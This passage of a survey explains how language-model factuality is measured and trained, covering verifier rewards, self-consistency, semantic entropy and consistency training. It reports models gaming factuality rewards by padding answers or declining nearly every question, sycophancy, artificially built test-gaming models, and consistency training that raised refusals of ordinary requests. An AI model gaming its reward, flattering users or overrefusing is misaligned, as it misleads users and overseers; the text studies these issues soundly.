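r = S/(T + 1) + 0.1w

S is again the number of supported claims, and T is the total number of claims. w is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer to a reference answer, and 0 otherwise. An answer with five supported claims out of ten gets 5/11, or 0.45, from the first term. Adding ten true but irrelevant claims raises this to 15/21, or 0.71. This gain of 0.26 is larger than the drop in score when w goes from 1 to 0.

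Amatya and colleagues found answers that scored well this way. In a training run without the second term, they asked the model for a biography of a garden designer named Diego Suarez. It replied that it had no information about him, then explained what garden designers do and named some famous ones. Nearly every claim was true, and the factuality part of the reward was 0.93, but the answer contained no information about Suarez.

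*Learning to Reason for Factuality* reports that the second term, for relevance, largely solved this problem. When the researchers rewarded factuality alone, a judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's in only 43.5% of comparisons. Adding the relevance term raised this to 54.4%, and factual precision was 23.1 points higher than the original model's. Amatya and colleagues saw no measurable benefit from the term, but they trained for only about a tenth as many steps.

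Other rewards led models to write less. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that a model avoided errors by giving overly brief answers. The researchers tried adding a reward for answers that a judge rated more informative than the original model's. This hardly increased the number of claims, perhaps because the original answers contained so many hallucinations that the judge preferred the short ones. They also tried scoring answers by their number of claims relative to the original model's, which penalises brevity directly but puts less weight on avoiding errors.

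A model can also avoid errors by declining to answer. The KnowRL method gives 2 points for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for declining. If the model is right with probability p, answering earns an average of 2p − (1 − p), or 3p − 1, which is more than declining earns only if p is above 2/3. Subtracting one point from each score gives the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues propose, with a confidence threshold of 2/3.

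Amatya and colleagues tested the published KnowRL model on 500 SimpleQA questions. The model declined 10.2% of them before training and 93.0% afterwards. Correct answers fell from nine to two, and wrong answers fell from about 440 to 33. The reported accuracy still rose from 2.0% to 5.7%, because it counts only the questions that the model attempted. A user who would be harmed by a wrong answer is better off with the trained model.

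The same reward can produce very different behaviour. In one of Amatya and colleagues' training runs, the model soon declined almost every question. In another, which used a different learning rate and first trained the model on examples, it declined 0.2% of questions.

Amatya and colleagues compared five methods on the same small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table shows results on 1,000 SimpleQA questions and 490 biographies. The share of wrong answers is 100% minus the shares of correct and declined answers.

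| Training | Correct | Declined | Wrong | Claims per biography | Factual precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4% | 81.2% | 15.4% | 27.6 | 35.1% |
| FLAME | 3.2% | 85.1% | 11.7% | 23.5 | 33.8% |
| FactAlign | 3.2% | 81.3% | 15.5% | 27.1 | 34.3% |
| KnowRL | 3.2% | 82.2% | 14.6% | 29.8 | 28.1% |
| FactGRPO | 5.2% | 41.4% | 53.4% | 25.4 | 34.2% |
| FAITH | 4.9% | 0.0% | 95.1% | 0.6 | 37.4% |

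FAITH would rank first on precision alone, because its average biography shrank from 274 words to three. It also never declined a SimpleQA question, so it got 95% of them wrong.

Most of these changes happened during the first stage of FAITH and FactGRPO, which trains the model on example answers, and the reward stage that followed changed little. FAITH's examples were short answers to quiz questions, which would explain the three-word biographies.

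None of the five methods substantially improved factuality. The experiment used one small model, trained it once per method and updated only a small set of added parameters. The original FactGRPO researchers trained for much longer and reported that precision on biographies rose from 25.9% to 47.1%. The comparison shows that published gains may not carry over to another training set-up, but it doesn't prove that verifier rewards cannot work.

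### The Air Canada claims

Suppose a verifier receives the chatbot's answer as three separate claims, with Air Canada's rule as the evidence. It should label the after-travel claim as refuted and the 90-day claim as undecided. Unlike the Licensing Oracle, it could accept the fare claim, because a language model can infer from a rule about bereavement fares that the airline offers them. The factual precision would then be one in three.

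A verifier with only two labels would reject both of the other claims. The airline's staff would not learn that one contradicts the policy, while the other might be true but needs a better source.

The verdicts could change if the verifier used web search results as evidence. A page about another airline that accepts late requests might lead the verifier to approve the after-travel claim. A page about ordinary refunds that mentions 90 days might seem to support the deadline. Jia and colleagues' measure of numerical agreement would give that page a perfect score if neither the claim nor the evidence contained any other number. Their method gives extra weight to evidence that contains key terms from the question, but this would help only if the refund page didn't mention bereavement.

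How a system combines the labels matters as much as the labels. If the chatbot had added seven true statements about baggage and check-in, the answer's factual precision would have risen from one in three to eight in ten. A system that released every answer with precision above 75% would have sent Moffatt the same false advice. Factual precision gives every claim equal weight, but only one of these claims led him to buy full-price tickets expecting a refund.

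### What a label certifies

A standard of truthfulness requires a system to state only what is true. Nobody can enforce this directly, because nobody has a complete list of truths to check statements against. Enforcers instead set a standard of credibility, which requires statements to pass a particular procedure. For example, a label of "supported" means that one model extracted a claim, a search found some text, and another model judged that the text supports the claim.

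The difference between the two standards grows when developers train models to pass the procedure. Training rewards any answer that gets a high score, including padded answers, answers too short to contain errors, and false claims that the verifier tends to accept. A verifier that was 97% accurate on ordinary answers may be less accurate on answers from a model trained against it. Developers can test for this by having people check a fresh sample of the trained model's answers, or by using a verifier and evidence not used in training.

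If a product labels unsupported claims, users may reasonably trust the unlabeled ones more, which makes each error the verifier misses more harmful. A label is more useful if it links to the evidence and gives the date of the check, because readers can then see whether the source covers the case.

Even a perfect verifier of individual claims would miss what an answer leaves out. The chatbot could have told Moffatt that Air Canada offers bereavement fares and that customers can request a refund through a form on its website. If both statements were true, the answer would have a factual precision of 100%. He could still have concluded that he should travel first and apply later, because the answer omitted the rule against requests made after travel.

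## Comparing a model's answers with each other

A developer can also look for errors without documents, stored facts or formal rules, by asking a model the same question several times and comparing the answers. In Kalai and colleagues' test of four models on SimpleQA, withholding answers that changed on a second attempt removed between a third and two-thirds of each model's errors. But a model sometimes repeats the same wrong answer, and how far a developer can trust consistent answers depends on why it does.

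### When agreement is evidence

Philosophers have studied this problem using the example of witnesses. C. I. Lewis argued in 1946 that when several unreliable witnesses independently tell the same story, their agreement can make it highly probable, because each false witness could have told any of a great many stories. He added that each witness must be at least slightly credible to begin with. Laurence BonJour rejected this condition in 1985, arguing that close enough agreement among independent witnesses shows that they are telling the truth, even if no single report deserves any belief on its own.

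Michael Huemer argued in 1997, and Erik Olsson proved more generally in 2002, that Lewis was right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in an entry that Olsson wrote, sets out the proof for two witnesses who both report a claim A. Call the reports E₁ and E₂. The witnesses are independent if, for anyone who already knows whether A is true, one report gives no further information about the other. A witness has no individual credibility if the report leaves the probability of A unchanged, which means that the witness is as likely to report A when it is false as when it is true. Together, these conditions give:

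P(E₁, E₂ | A) = P(E₁ | A) · P(E₂ | A) = P(E₁ | ¬A) · P(E₂ | ¬A) = P(E₁, E₂ | ¬A)

The two reports are equally likely whether A is true or false, so they don't change its probability. Agreeing reports from even slightly credible witnesses can raise it a lot. Suppose each witness reports A 60% of the time when it is true and 40% of the time when it is false. Starting from even odds, one report raises the probability of A to 60%, two raise it to 69% and five raise it to 88%.

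Lewis is also right that agreement is stronger evidence when there are more possible stories. Suppose two witnesses each know the culprit with 20% probability and otherwise name a suspect at random. If there are two equally likely suspects and the witnesses agree, they are right with 69% probability. With 100 equally likely suspects, that rises to 87%, even though each suspect initially had a 1% chance of being the culprit. Agreement between a model's answers should therefore count for more when the question asks for a birthday than when it asks for a yes or no, as long as the wrong answers are random.

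Coherence can mislead even when the witnesses are independent and credible. Philosophers have proposed several measures of coherence, such as the probability that all the statements in a set are true divided by the probability that at least one is. These measures use only the probabilities of the statements, not the reliability of the sources. In 2003, Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann showed why this matters, using two sets of three statements. One set is more likely to be true if the sources are fairly unreliable, and the other is more likely to be true if the sources are more reliable. A measure that ignores reliability ranks the sets the same way in both cases, so it must be wrong in one. Olsson reached a similar result in 2005 with a different argument.

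Some philosophers dispute these results. Huemer now considers his own 1997 argument mistaken because he thinks it relies on a standard definition that doesn't capture what independence means. In *Witness agreement and the truth-conduciveness of coherentist justification*, Roche accepts that witnesses need individual credibility but argues that coherence theories of justification can allow for it. Others defend coherence as a rule of thumb. In Staffan Angere's computer simulations, the more coherent set was usually also the more probable one, for almost every established measure of coherence.

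A language model has individual credibility on a subject if its answers are more likely to be correct than random guesses. It gets this credibility from training on what people wrote about the world, so even a check that compares the model's answers only with each other depends indirectly on outside information.

### Guesses and misconceptions

Repeated samples from one model are not independent in the philosophers' sense. If the model has learned a wrong birthday, seeing it once makes it likely to appear again. The calculation therefore has to start from how often whole groups of samples agree:

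P(right | agree) = p·a / (p·a + (1 − p)·b)

- p is the probability that the answer is right before the comparison.
- a is the probability that all the samples agree when the answer is right.
- b is the probability that they all agree when it is wrong.

Suppose a model's answer has a 50% chance of being right, and five samples agree 90% of the time when it is. If wrong answers are guesses that agree only 5% of the time, agreement raises the probability that the answer is right to about 95%. If wrong answers are learned misconceptions that also agree 90% of the time, the probability stays at 50%.

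Real errors are a mixture of misconceptions and guesses. If one wrong answer in five is a misconception, b is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05, or 0.22, and agreement raises the probability to 80%. Taking more samples would make the guesses agree less often, but even if they never agreed, the misconceptions would keep b at 0.18 and the probability at 83%.

Disagreement between samples is a more reliable sign of error than agreement is of correctness. With the same mixture, an answer that changes between samples has an 11% chance of being right.

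### Voting and SelfCheckGPT

The simplest way to use several samples is to take the most common answer, a method called self-consistency. It suits problems with short final answers, such as sums, where different mistakes in the working usually lead to different results. Voting increases the chance of getting whichever answer the model gives most often, even if that answer is wrong. If a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly in 60% of samples, a majority vote among five samples is right 68% of the time. If the model is right in only 40% of samples, the vote is right 32% of the time.

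Voting works poorly on long answers such as biographies, because no two will match. SelfCheckGPT, which Potsawee Manakul and colleagues introduced in 2023, checks a long answer sentence by sentence. The model writes its answer and then several more from the same prompt. Another program scores each sentence of the original against each extra answer, giving 0 if the extra answer supports the sentence and 1 if it doesn't. Suppose the original says that a scientist was born in Leeds, one extra answer agrees and four name other cities. The sentence's average score is 0.8, which marks it as suspicious.

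According to the survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), the method assumes that a model states facts consistently but varies what it makes up. A true but obscure detail can score badly if the other answers leave it out.

### Semantic entropy

In 2023, Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced semantic entropy, a single number that measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning. The program samples N answers and sorts them into clusters with the same meaning, so that "3 July" and "He was born on July 3rd" count as one answer. A small model trained to recognise entailment checks whether two answers entail each other. "He was born on 3 July" entails "He was born in July", but the reverse is false, so these two answers belong in different clusters.

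The formula, as Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, give it, is:

SE(x) = −Σ p(Cₖ) log p(Cₖ), where p(Cₖ) = |Cₖ| / N

Cₖ is one of the clusters, |Cₖ| is the number of answers in it, and the sum covers all the clusters. If seven of ten answers give 3 July, two give 15 June and one gives 1 January, the entropy is 0.80, using natural logarithms. The entropy would be 2.30 if all ten dates were different and 0 if they were all the same. The developer chooses an entropy threshold above which the system abstains.

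High entropy doesn't always indicate an error. Pawar and colleagues give the example of asking how many jurors sit in a criminal trial. The answers 6, 7, 12 and 15 are all accepted because the number depends on the jurisdiction.

Low entropy is even less informative when the errors are common misconceptions. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested the method on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about such misconceptions. Average entropy was lower for correct answers (0.060) than for incorrect ones (0.115), but the AUROC was only 0.58. Probes on the model's activations scored between 0.77 and 0.92.

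Pawar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on seven collections of questions and documents. The share of hallucinated answers with all samples in one cluster, and therefore zero entropy, ranged from 39% to 99%. For GPT-5.4, the standard method's AUROC was between 0.48 and 0.62.

Part of this failure comes from the clustering. Pawar and colleagues grouped answers by the similarity of their vectors instead of testing entailment, and two answers that differ only in a year or a digit can have very similar vectors. A related measure that uses the degree of similarity instead of sorting answers into clusters raised the AUROC for GPT-5.4 from 0.49 to 0.75 on financial summaries and from 0.50 to 0.77 on handwritten cheques, so the clustering had evidently grouped together answers that differed.

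Token probabilities can reveal some of the errors that clustering misses, because a model may write the same wrong date ten times while giving it only moderate probability. But they also miss some errors. Depending on the collection, between 21% and 56% of the hallucinations that formed a single cluster had lower token uncertainty than the median answer without a hallucination.

### How many errors repeat

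Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how repeated errors change with model size. They took a model's default answer to each question and sampled 15 more. They counted a "self-consistent error" when all 16 answers were wrong and had the same meaning. Across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, errors that varied across samples became much rarer as the models grew, while self-consistent errors stayed about as frequent or increased slightly. Self-consistent errors therefore make up a larger share of the errors in larger models.

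Semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92 on the varying errors and between 0.36 and 0.54 on the self-consistent ones. The lower scores largely follow from how Tan and colleagues defined self-consistent errors. They selected errors whose samples agreed, so the entropy is at or near zero, while some correct answers vary and have higher entropy. The finding about frequency is therefore more informative.

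The count also depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how often the model picks less likely tokens. Tan and colleagues used 0.5. *HACK* (2025) found more high-certainty hallucinations in Mistral models at 0.5 than at 1.

Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) studied medical questions in *Unanimously Wrong*. Their system samples eight answers and, if they disagree, searches for documents and samples again. The table shows how often all eight of Qwen3-8B's first-round answers agreed, and how often the unanimous answer was wrong.

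| Questions | Unanimous at once | Of these, wrong |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 59% | 13.4% |
| MMLU-Pro, medicine | 59% | 17.7% |
| MedMCQA | 55% | 22.3% |
| MedXpertQA (expert level) | 29% | 79.0% |

On the expert questions, a unanimous answer was usually wrong. Answers were also more often wrong when they took longer to agree. On MedQA, the error rate rose from 13.4% when the answers agreed at once to 58.2% when they agreed in the fourth round. The prompt for these later rounds included an instruction to answer with "lower entropy", which in effect encouraged the samples to converge.

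The models in this experiment were all small, at about 8 billion parameters, but larger models also repeat errors. Of the answers that passed the agreement check in Kalai and colleagues' SimpleQA test, about 13% were wrong for Gemini 3 Pro, 25% for GPT-5, 29% for Grok 4 and 37% for Claude Opus 4.5. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) reports a smaller test that checked each trivia answer against three additional samples. All three samples supported the wrong answer in four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Claude Sonnet's eight.

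### Trying to disturb a wrong consensus

Resampling changes only the random choice of tokens, but a developer can also reword the question. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) separates errors that at least one equivalent wording corrects, which it calls semantic illusions, from errors that survive every wording, which it calls confabulations. Researchers on semantic entropy instead use "confabulation" for errors that change from sample to sample. A confabulation in the paper's sense produces no disagreement when the question is reworded. Rewording can expose a semantic illusion by producing a disagreement, but without an answer key the developer can't tell which wording produced the right answer.

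Another option is to ask a different model. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently repeated only 9.6% of Qwen2.5-14B's self-consistent errors. They used this difference to improve truth probes. A probe on the first model's activations scored between 0.75 and 0.86 on self-consistent errors when they trained and tested it on the same kind of question. Adding activations from a second model that read the answer raised this to between 0.81 and 0.93. They trained both probes on labelled errors, so the improvement did not come from comparing answers alone.

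Models share more errors in some subjects than in others. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when several models missed a multiple-choice question, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but counting votes could not identify which model that was. The 87% figure is compatible with Tan and colleagues' 9.6% because it covers only models that were wrong, whereas the 9.6% also counts cases where the second model was right.

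Even a strong panel can agree unanimously on a wrong answer. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found four such cases among 198 science problems, or about 2%. Each came from a convention or assumption that the models shared, such as reporting an enthalpy (a measure of heat) per mole. Hossain and colleagues also found that errors were about as correlated between model judges from different providers as between judges from the same provider.

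Wang and colleagues tried to test whether a consensus was correct by examining the reasons behind it. They expected eight answers based on knowledge to share the same reason, and eight based on a shared misconception to have different ones. Their measure of how well the reasons supported one another was only a weak guide to correctness, with an AUROC of 0.59 on MedQA and 0.61 on MMLU-Pro.

A model can also give a correct answer with a wrong explanation, or the reverse. Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, had language models tune software and explain their choices. In compiler optimisation, where the models could observe little of the underlying cause, they often improved the program but gave the wrong reason for the improvement. In a second task, with more informative measurements, they often diagnosed the problem correctly but failed to fix it.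 The explanations were equally coherent in both tasks.

Wang and colleagues had somewhat more success with counter-evidence. Their method, ProbeGuard, searches medical texts for material that supports a different answer, then asks the model the question eight more times with this material in the prompt. Across three sets of questions, this changed 14.0% to 26.5% of wrong consensuses, compared with 3.3% to 5.5% of correct ones. Telling the model to play devil's advocate, without new documents, changed none of the 746 unanimous answers on MedQA. New information from outside the model therefore caused the changes. Even so, about three-quarters or more of the wrong consensuses did not change.

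ProbeGuard uses these signals to decide when to abstain, and calibrates its threshold on questions with known answers to keep the error rate below a chosen limit. With a limit of 15%, it answered 55% of the unanimous MedQA questions, and 9.0% of those answers were wrong. Answering every unanimous question would also have met the limit, with an error rate of 13.4%. With more calibration data, ProbeGuard could guarantee a 10% limit, but it then answered only 22% of the questions.

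### Checks across related questions

A model that always gives the same answer to a question may still contradict that answer when asked a related question. The simplest checks use basic rules of probability. If a model gives a 60% chance that a factory will close and a 60% chance that it won't, its probabilities add up to 120%. Someone who bought a bet on each outcome at those prices, with the winning bet paying $1, would spend $1.20 and get back $1 whatever happened. Daniel Paleka and colleagues use losses of this kind to score language models that make forecasts. As with contrast-consistent search, a model can pass this check even if it has the two probabilities the wrong way round.

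Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested a more demanding rule, the law of total probability:

P(X) = Σ P(z) · P(X | z)

X is the event in question, and z is one possible state of something the model has to infer. In one item, three news sources disagree about whether a textile plant will close, and a table shows how accurate some of their past reports were. The model has to infer whether one source, the Vigoum Gazette, is careful. The correct probability that it is careful is 0.258. The plant closes with probability 0.114 if the Gazette is careful and 0.374 if it is careless, so the overall probability of closure is 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

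Potash asked for each probability in a separate conversation, then compared the model's direct answer for X with the total from its other answers. He measured the gap in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). Near a probability of 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points.

Potash asked some items in three wordings to estimate how much of the gap persisted when the wording changed. The table gives the average gap on 90 items, the persistent gap on a smaller set, and the correlation between the size of a gap and the error in the model's direct answer. The persistent gap is an average that gives large gaps more weight, so it can exceed the average gap. An asterisk marks persistent gaps that are statistically distinguishable from zero.

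| Model | Average gap | Persistent gap | Correlation with error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08* | 0.62 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27* | 0.53 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28* | 0.49 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.55 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35* | 0.40 |

The average gap varied about 4.5-fold between models. GLM and Gemini had the same average, but averaging several answers would reduce GLM's gaps, which mostly changed with the wording, whereas Gemini's persisted and asking again would not remove them. Longer reasoning didn't explain the differences. The two most coherent models used about 400 and 500 tokens of reasoning per answer, while DeepSeek used 16,900.

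A large gap was a useful warning that the direct answer might be inaccurate. When the gap exceeded 0.5, the direct answer's average error was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large as when the gap was 0.1 or less, although GPT had only two gaps that large and Opus only four. Part of this relationship is simple arithmetic, because two estimates that are far apart cannot both be close to the truth. Potash measured the relationship using the gap from a single wording, so the result doesn't show that the part of the gap that persists across wordings predicts errors better than the part that varies.

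One item shows how the check can expose an error. Technicians had charged some batteries slowly, mostly ones from a production line whose batteries kept their capacity better under slow charging. DeepSeek had to estimate what percentage of all the batteries would keep their capacity if charged slowly. It answered 67.35%, the rate among only the batteries the technicians had charged slowly. Its separate answers about each production line were correct, and together they gave the true figure of 60.5%.

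In that case, the total was right and the direct answer was wrong, but this was not a general pattern. When the gap was large, the total was closer to the truth in 64% of cases for Gemini but only 28% for Haiku. A developer would need questions with known answers to learn whether to prefer the total or the direct answer for a given model. Even when the gap was 0.1 or less, direct answers had an average error of 0.21 to 0.41 log-odds, or about 5 to 10 percentage points near 50%.

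### The Air Canada claims

Suppose a language model wrote the Air Canada chatbot's answer and had learned the wrong rule as a fixed fact. It would tell each of five customers who asked about bereavement fares that they could apply within 90 days, even after travelling. A majority vote would select that answer, its semantic entropy would be zero, and SelfCheckGPT would find support for every sentence. If the model repeats wrong rules as consistently as right ones, the agreement among the five answers would not change the probability that the advice is correct.

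The result would be different if the model had no information about the deadline and made one up each time. The samples might say 30, 60 and 90 days. Semantic entropy for the whole answer would be high, and a system that abstained would have protected Moffatt. SelfCheckGPT, which checks each sentence separately, would flag the 90-day claim but could pass the after-travel claim, because every sample allows requests after travel. If it did, a system that deleted only the flagged sentence would keep the after-travel claim, which the stored rule contradicts, and remove the 90-day claim, which the rule neither supports nor contradicts.

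Related questions might also expose the false claim. A developer could ask whether a customer who flew home yesterday can still apply, and whether customers must apply before they travel. A model that had learned only the wrong rule would answer yes and then no, which is consistent. If it had also learned the text of the airline's web page, it might contradict itself by answering yes to both. The system could then pass the question to an employee, but the answers alone would not show which one matched the airline's policy.

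A search for counter-evidence could have found the page the chatbot linked to, which excludes late requests. The model might still have kept its answer after reading the page, as happened with most of the wrong consensuses in Wang and colleagues' tests.

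## Training models to be consistent

A developer can try to remove contradictions from a model instead of looking for them in its answers. In *Position*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that ordinary training leaves contradictions in place because it scores each answer separately. If a model tells one user that an essay is strong and another that the same essay is weak, both replies may score well, and the contradiction appears only when someone compares them.

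### Scoring answers together

Pres and colleagues propose a consistency function, φ, that scores how well two or more answers fit together. In its simplest form, φ is 0 if the answers are consistent and −1 if they aren't. Training then maximises:

L(θ) + λ·E[φ]

- θ stands for the model's parameters.
- L(θ) is the usual training objective, written so that higher is better. It rises when the model reproduces its training text or earns rewards.
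- E[φ] is the average consistency score over groups of related questions, with the answers sampled from the model.
- λ sets how much consistency counts.

If λ is 0.5 and the model contradicts itself on 20% of pairs, the second term is −0.1. A developer can also use φ to filter sets of answers, either discarding inconsistent ones when the model is in use or fine-tuning the model (training it further) on those that pass.

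One kind of φ tests invariance, meaning that the same question should get the same answer however the user frames it. Models often fail this test through sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's stated opinion. A model that answers "4" to "What is 2 + 2?" should still answer "4" when the user adds "I think it's 5."

Another kind tests logical dependence. If a model accepts a fact, its answers to related questions should change to match. For example, Pres and colleagues say that a model trained to accept that Meiji was the last emperor of modern Japan should then reject the statement that the Meiji era occurred during Japan's feudal period. Their φ requires the model to call one of two contradictory statements true and the other false.

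Both statements in this example are false. The one presented as fact is wrong because Emperor Taishō succeeded Meiji in 1912, and the other is wrong because the Meiji era followed the feudal period. A model that correctly called both false would score −1, while a model that accepted the supposed fact and rejected the other statement would get the highest score. The rule works for a statement and its exact negation, but not for two statements that can both be false.

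Pres and colleagues expect language models to judge consistency in many cases, because comparing two answers is easier than writing consistent ones. But a judge model can make the same mistakes as any other verifier. They also acknowledge that one use of φ, training a model so that its stated confidence matches how often it is right, needs an external source to identify which answers are right.

### Consistent answers that are useless or reversed

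A model that replies "I don't know" to every question is perfectly invariant, and so is one that always replies "7". Pres and colleagues warn that training on φ alone could produce a model so cautious that it never says enough to contradict itself. They recommend keeping the usual objective or limiting how far training can move the model from its starting point. When φ compares the model's answers only with each other, L(θ) is the only term that ties those answers to outside text, labels or rewards.

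Negation allows a less obvious solution:

| "Paris is in France" | "Paris is not in France" | φ |
|---|---|---|
| True | False | 0 |
| False | True | 0 |
| True | True | −1 |
| False | False | −1 |

The correct verdicts in the first row and the reversed ones in the second get the same score. If a model judges any number of such pairs correctly, reversing all its verdicts makes them all wrong but leaves φ at 0. Contrast-consistent search has the same ambiguity.

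Other logical relations can rule out a complete reversal. Suppose A is true and B is false, so "A and B" is false. Reversing all three verdicts makes A false, B true and "A and B" true, which is inconsistent. But a model could still mistakenly label B true, infer that "A and B" is true, and pass the consistency check.

A small calculation shows which solution training will reach. Suppose the model calls a statement true with probability p and its negation true with probability q, in separate conversations. The verdicts clash if both are "true" or both are "false", so:

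E[φ] = −[pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)]

If p is 0.7 and q is 0.4, the score is −0.46. It improves as p rises and q falls, so training moves p towards 1 and q towards 0. If p is 0.3 and q is 0.6, the score is again −0.46, but training now moves p towards 0 and q towards 1. In both cases, training makes the model certain of the answer it initially favoured. If the statement is true, the first model therefore becomes reliably right and the second reliably wrong.

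### Training on what a statement implies

An early method of this kind trains a model on the logical consequences of individual statements. *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability* (2024) sets two goals. The statements to which a model assigns high probability should be compatible with one another, and when it assigns high probability to a statement, it should do the same for whatever follows from that statement. A truthful model must meet both goals, but meeting them doesn't make a model truthful, because false statements can also be consistent with one another.

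The procedure begins with "seed documents". For each seed, the model writes statements and question-answer pairs that follow from it, and others that contradict it. One seed in the 2024 paper is "Country music originated in the United Kingdom", from which the model derives "The UK is famous for country music". In Pres and colleagues' framework, the method resembles one round of filtering for consistency and then fine-tuning on what remains.

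The seeds can come from a trusted source, a user or the model itself. With a verified seed, the method can correct many related answers without anyone writing them out. A false seed that passes the filter can spread errors to answers that nobody thought to check.

### Training against sycophancy

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, use a model's own answers to teach it to ignore a user's opinion. They ask the model a question and record its answer. They then add a misleading cue to the question, such as "I like answer A, but what do you think?", where A is wrong, and train the model to give its original answer. The same method can teach a model to ignore jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around its refusals.

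*Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) gives the loss as −Σ log π(y | x). Here y is the answer to the clean question, x is a wrapped version of that question, and π(y | x) is the probability that the model answers x with y. For one wrapped question, the loss is 0.69 if this probability is 50% and 0.11 if it is 90%. The loss does not depend on whether y is correct.

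Irpan and colleagues also tried training the model's activations instead of its answers. This method penalises differences between the activations for the clean and wrapped prompts, over the text that ends both prompts. They first tested the idea by copying activations from clean prompts into Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, while it processed the wrapped ones. The model then resisted the user's suggestion 86% of the time, compared with 49% without copying. When they copied activations at only one layer, it resisted 65% of the time.

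They then trained four Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and tested them on multiple-choice exam questions with a user's suggested answer added. Both versions of the training reduced sycophancy by about the same amount, without lowering accuracy on the unmodified questions. Fine-tuning on answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and weaker model, generally gave worse results than fine-tuning on each model's own answers.

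This training can make a model only as accurate as its answers to the clean questions. Suppose a model gets 70% of them right, but only 40% when the user suggests a wrong answer. If training made its answers perfectly consistent, the 40% would rise to 70%. On the other 30% of questions, the model would learn to repeat its wrong answer, and it might do so even when the user suggested the right one.

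Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested what happens when the starting model already behaves badly. They fine-tuned open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to produce 108 test models, each with one of four faults, and applied seven consistency methods to them. To induce sycophancy, they trained models on problems about greatest common divisors in which the user's proposed answer was always right and the model confirmed it. They then tested whether the models would also confirm wrong answers, such as that the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 is 8. (It is 6.)

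Consistency training reduced sycophancy in only 25% of 174 runs. The table shows the average percentage-point change in how often the models misbehaved for the two methods Irpan and colleagues used.

| Fault | Training on activations | Training on answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gaming a test instead of doing the task | −55.2 | −48.5 |
| Broad misbehaviour after training on narrow harmful examples | −17.2 | −17.5 |
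| Relying on a misleading pattern in the data | +9.5 | −13.2 |
| Sycophancy | +18.8 | +10.0 |

The runs varied widely. The increase in sycophancy from training on answers was not statistically significant, and neither were the two results for misleading patterns.

Africa and Mani attribute the conflict with Irpan and colleagues to the models' starting points. Irpan and colleagues' models usually gave good answers to clean questions, whereas the sycophantic test models often behaved badly even on those. This explanation is incomplete, because a clean question contains no opinion for a sycophantic model to agree with. However, the sycophantic models followed a rigid template of validation and praise, which they may have learned to produce in reply to almost any prompt. The test-gaming models' outputs varied much more, so consistency training had no single pattern to reinforce.

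Consistency may not cause all the improvements. When Africa and Mani fine-tuned each model on one of its own answers per question, without selecting or revising any, test-gaming fell by 7.1 points and sycophancy hardly changed. They infer that training on self-generated text suppresses unstable faults, while selecting among answers amplifies sycophancy. Sycophancy also rose when a separate reward model chose the answers, so an external judge doesn't prevent it by itself, perhaps because this one also scored agreeable answers higher.

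Consistency training raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in the test models built from base versions of Llama 3.1, but had almost no effect on those built from versions already trained to follow instructions. Africa and Mani recommend correcting sycophancy before training for consistency. Their study used only artificial faults, so it doesn't show how often naturally occurring ones would grow in this way.

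### Matching stated rules to behaviour

Consistency comes closest to truth when a model describes itself. The statement "I refuse requests for hate speech" is true if the model does refuse them, so comparing the statement with the model's behaviour directly tests whether it is true.

*Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) presents a training method that compares a model's descriptions of its behaviour with its actual behaviour. The model describes how it handles a type of request and, in a separate conversation, responds to a request of that type. A consistency function scores how well the description predicts the response. Explanation training then adjusts the descriptions to fit the behaviour, while behaviour training does the reverse.

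Their first test used 100 imaginary coins, each with its own probability of landing heads. They fine-tuned a model to produce sequences of flips for the coins, but told it the probabilities for only 50. Explanation training then rewarded the model for stating probabilities that made its own flips likely. For example, if it produces seven heads in ten flips, the log-likelihood is −6.1 for a stated probability of 0.7, −6.9 for 0.5 and −9.5 for 0.3, so 0.7 gets the highest reward.

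They trained on 40 of the other coins and kept ten for testing. On those ten, R², which measures how closely the stated probabilities matched the model's flips (1 is a perfect match), rose from 0.24 to 0.64. A model that had learned the true probabilities of the 40 coins scored 0.62. Self-CTRL's stated probabilities also matched the true ones about as well as they matched the flips. The model had learned to flip the coins from samples that followed the true probabilities, so its flips already reflected them.

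The second test concerned refusals by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A panel of language models judged whether its responses followed its stated rules. Gemini then used the rules to write new requests that the model should refuse or accept. Before explanation training, the model refused only 36% of the requests it should refuse under its rules. After it, the model refused 92% and still accepted 99% of those it should accept. Behaviour training reduced the success rate of harmful requests on a standard test from 15% to 0.5%, but it also raised refusals of ordinary requests from 1% to 10%, a considerable drawback for a general assistant.

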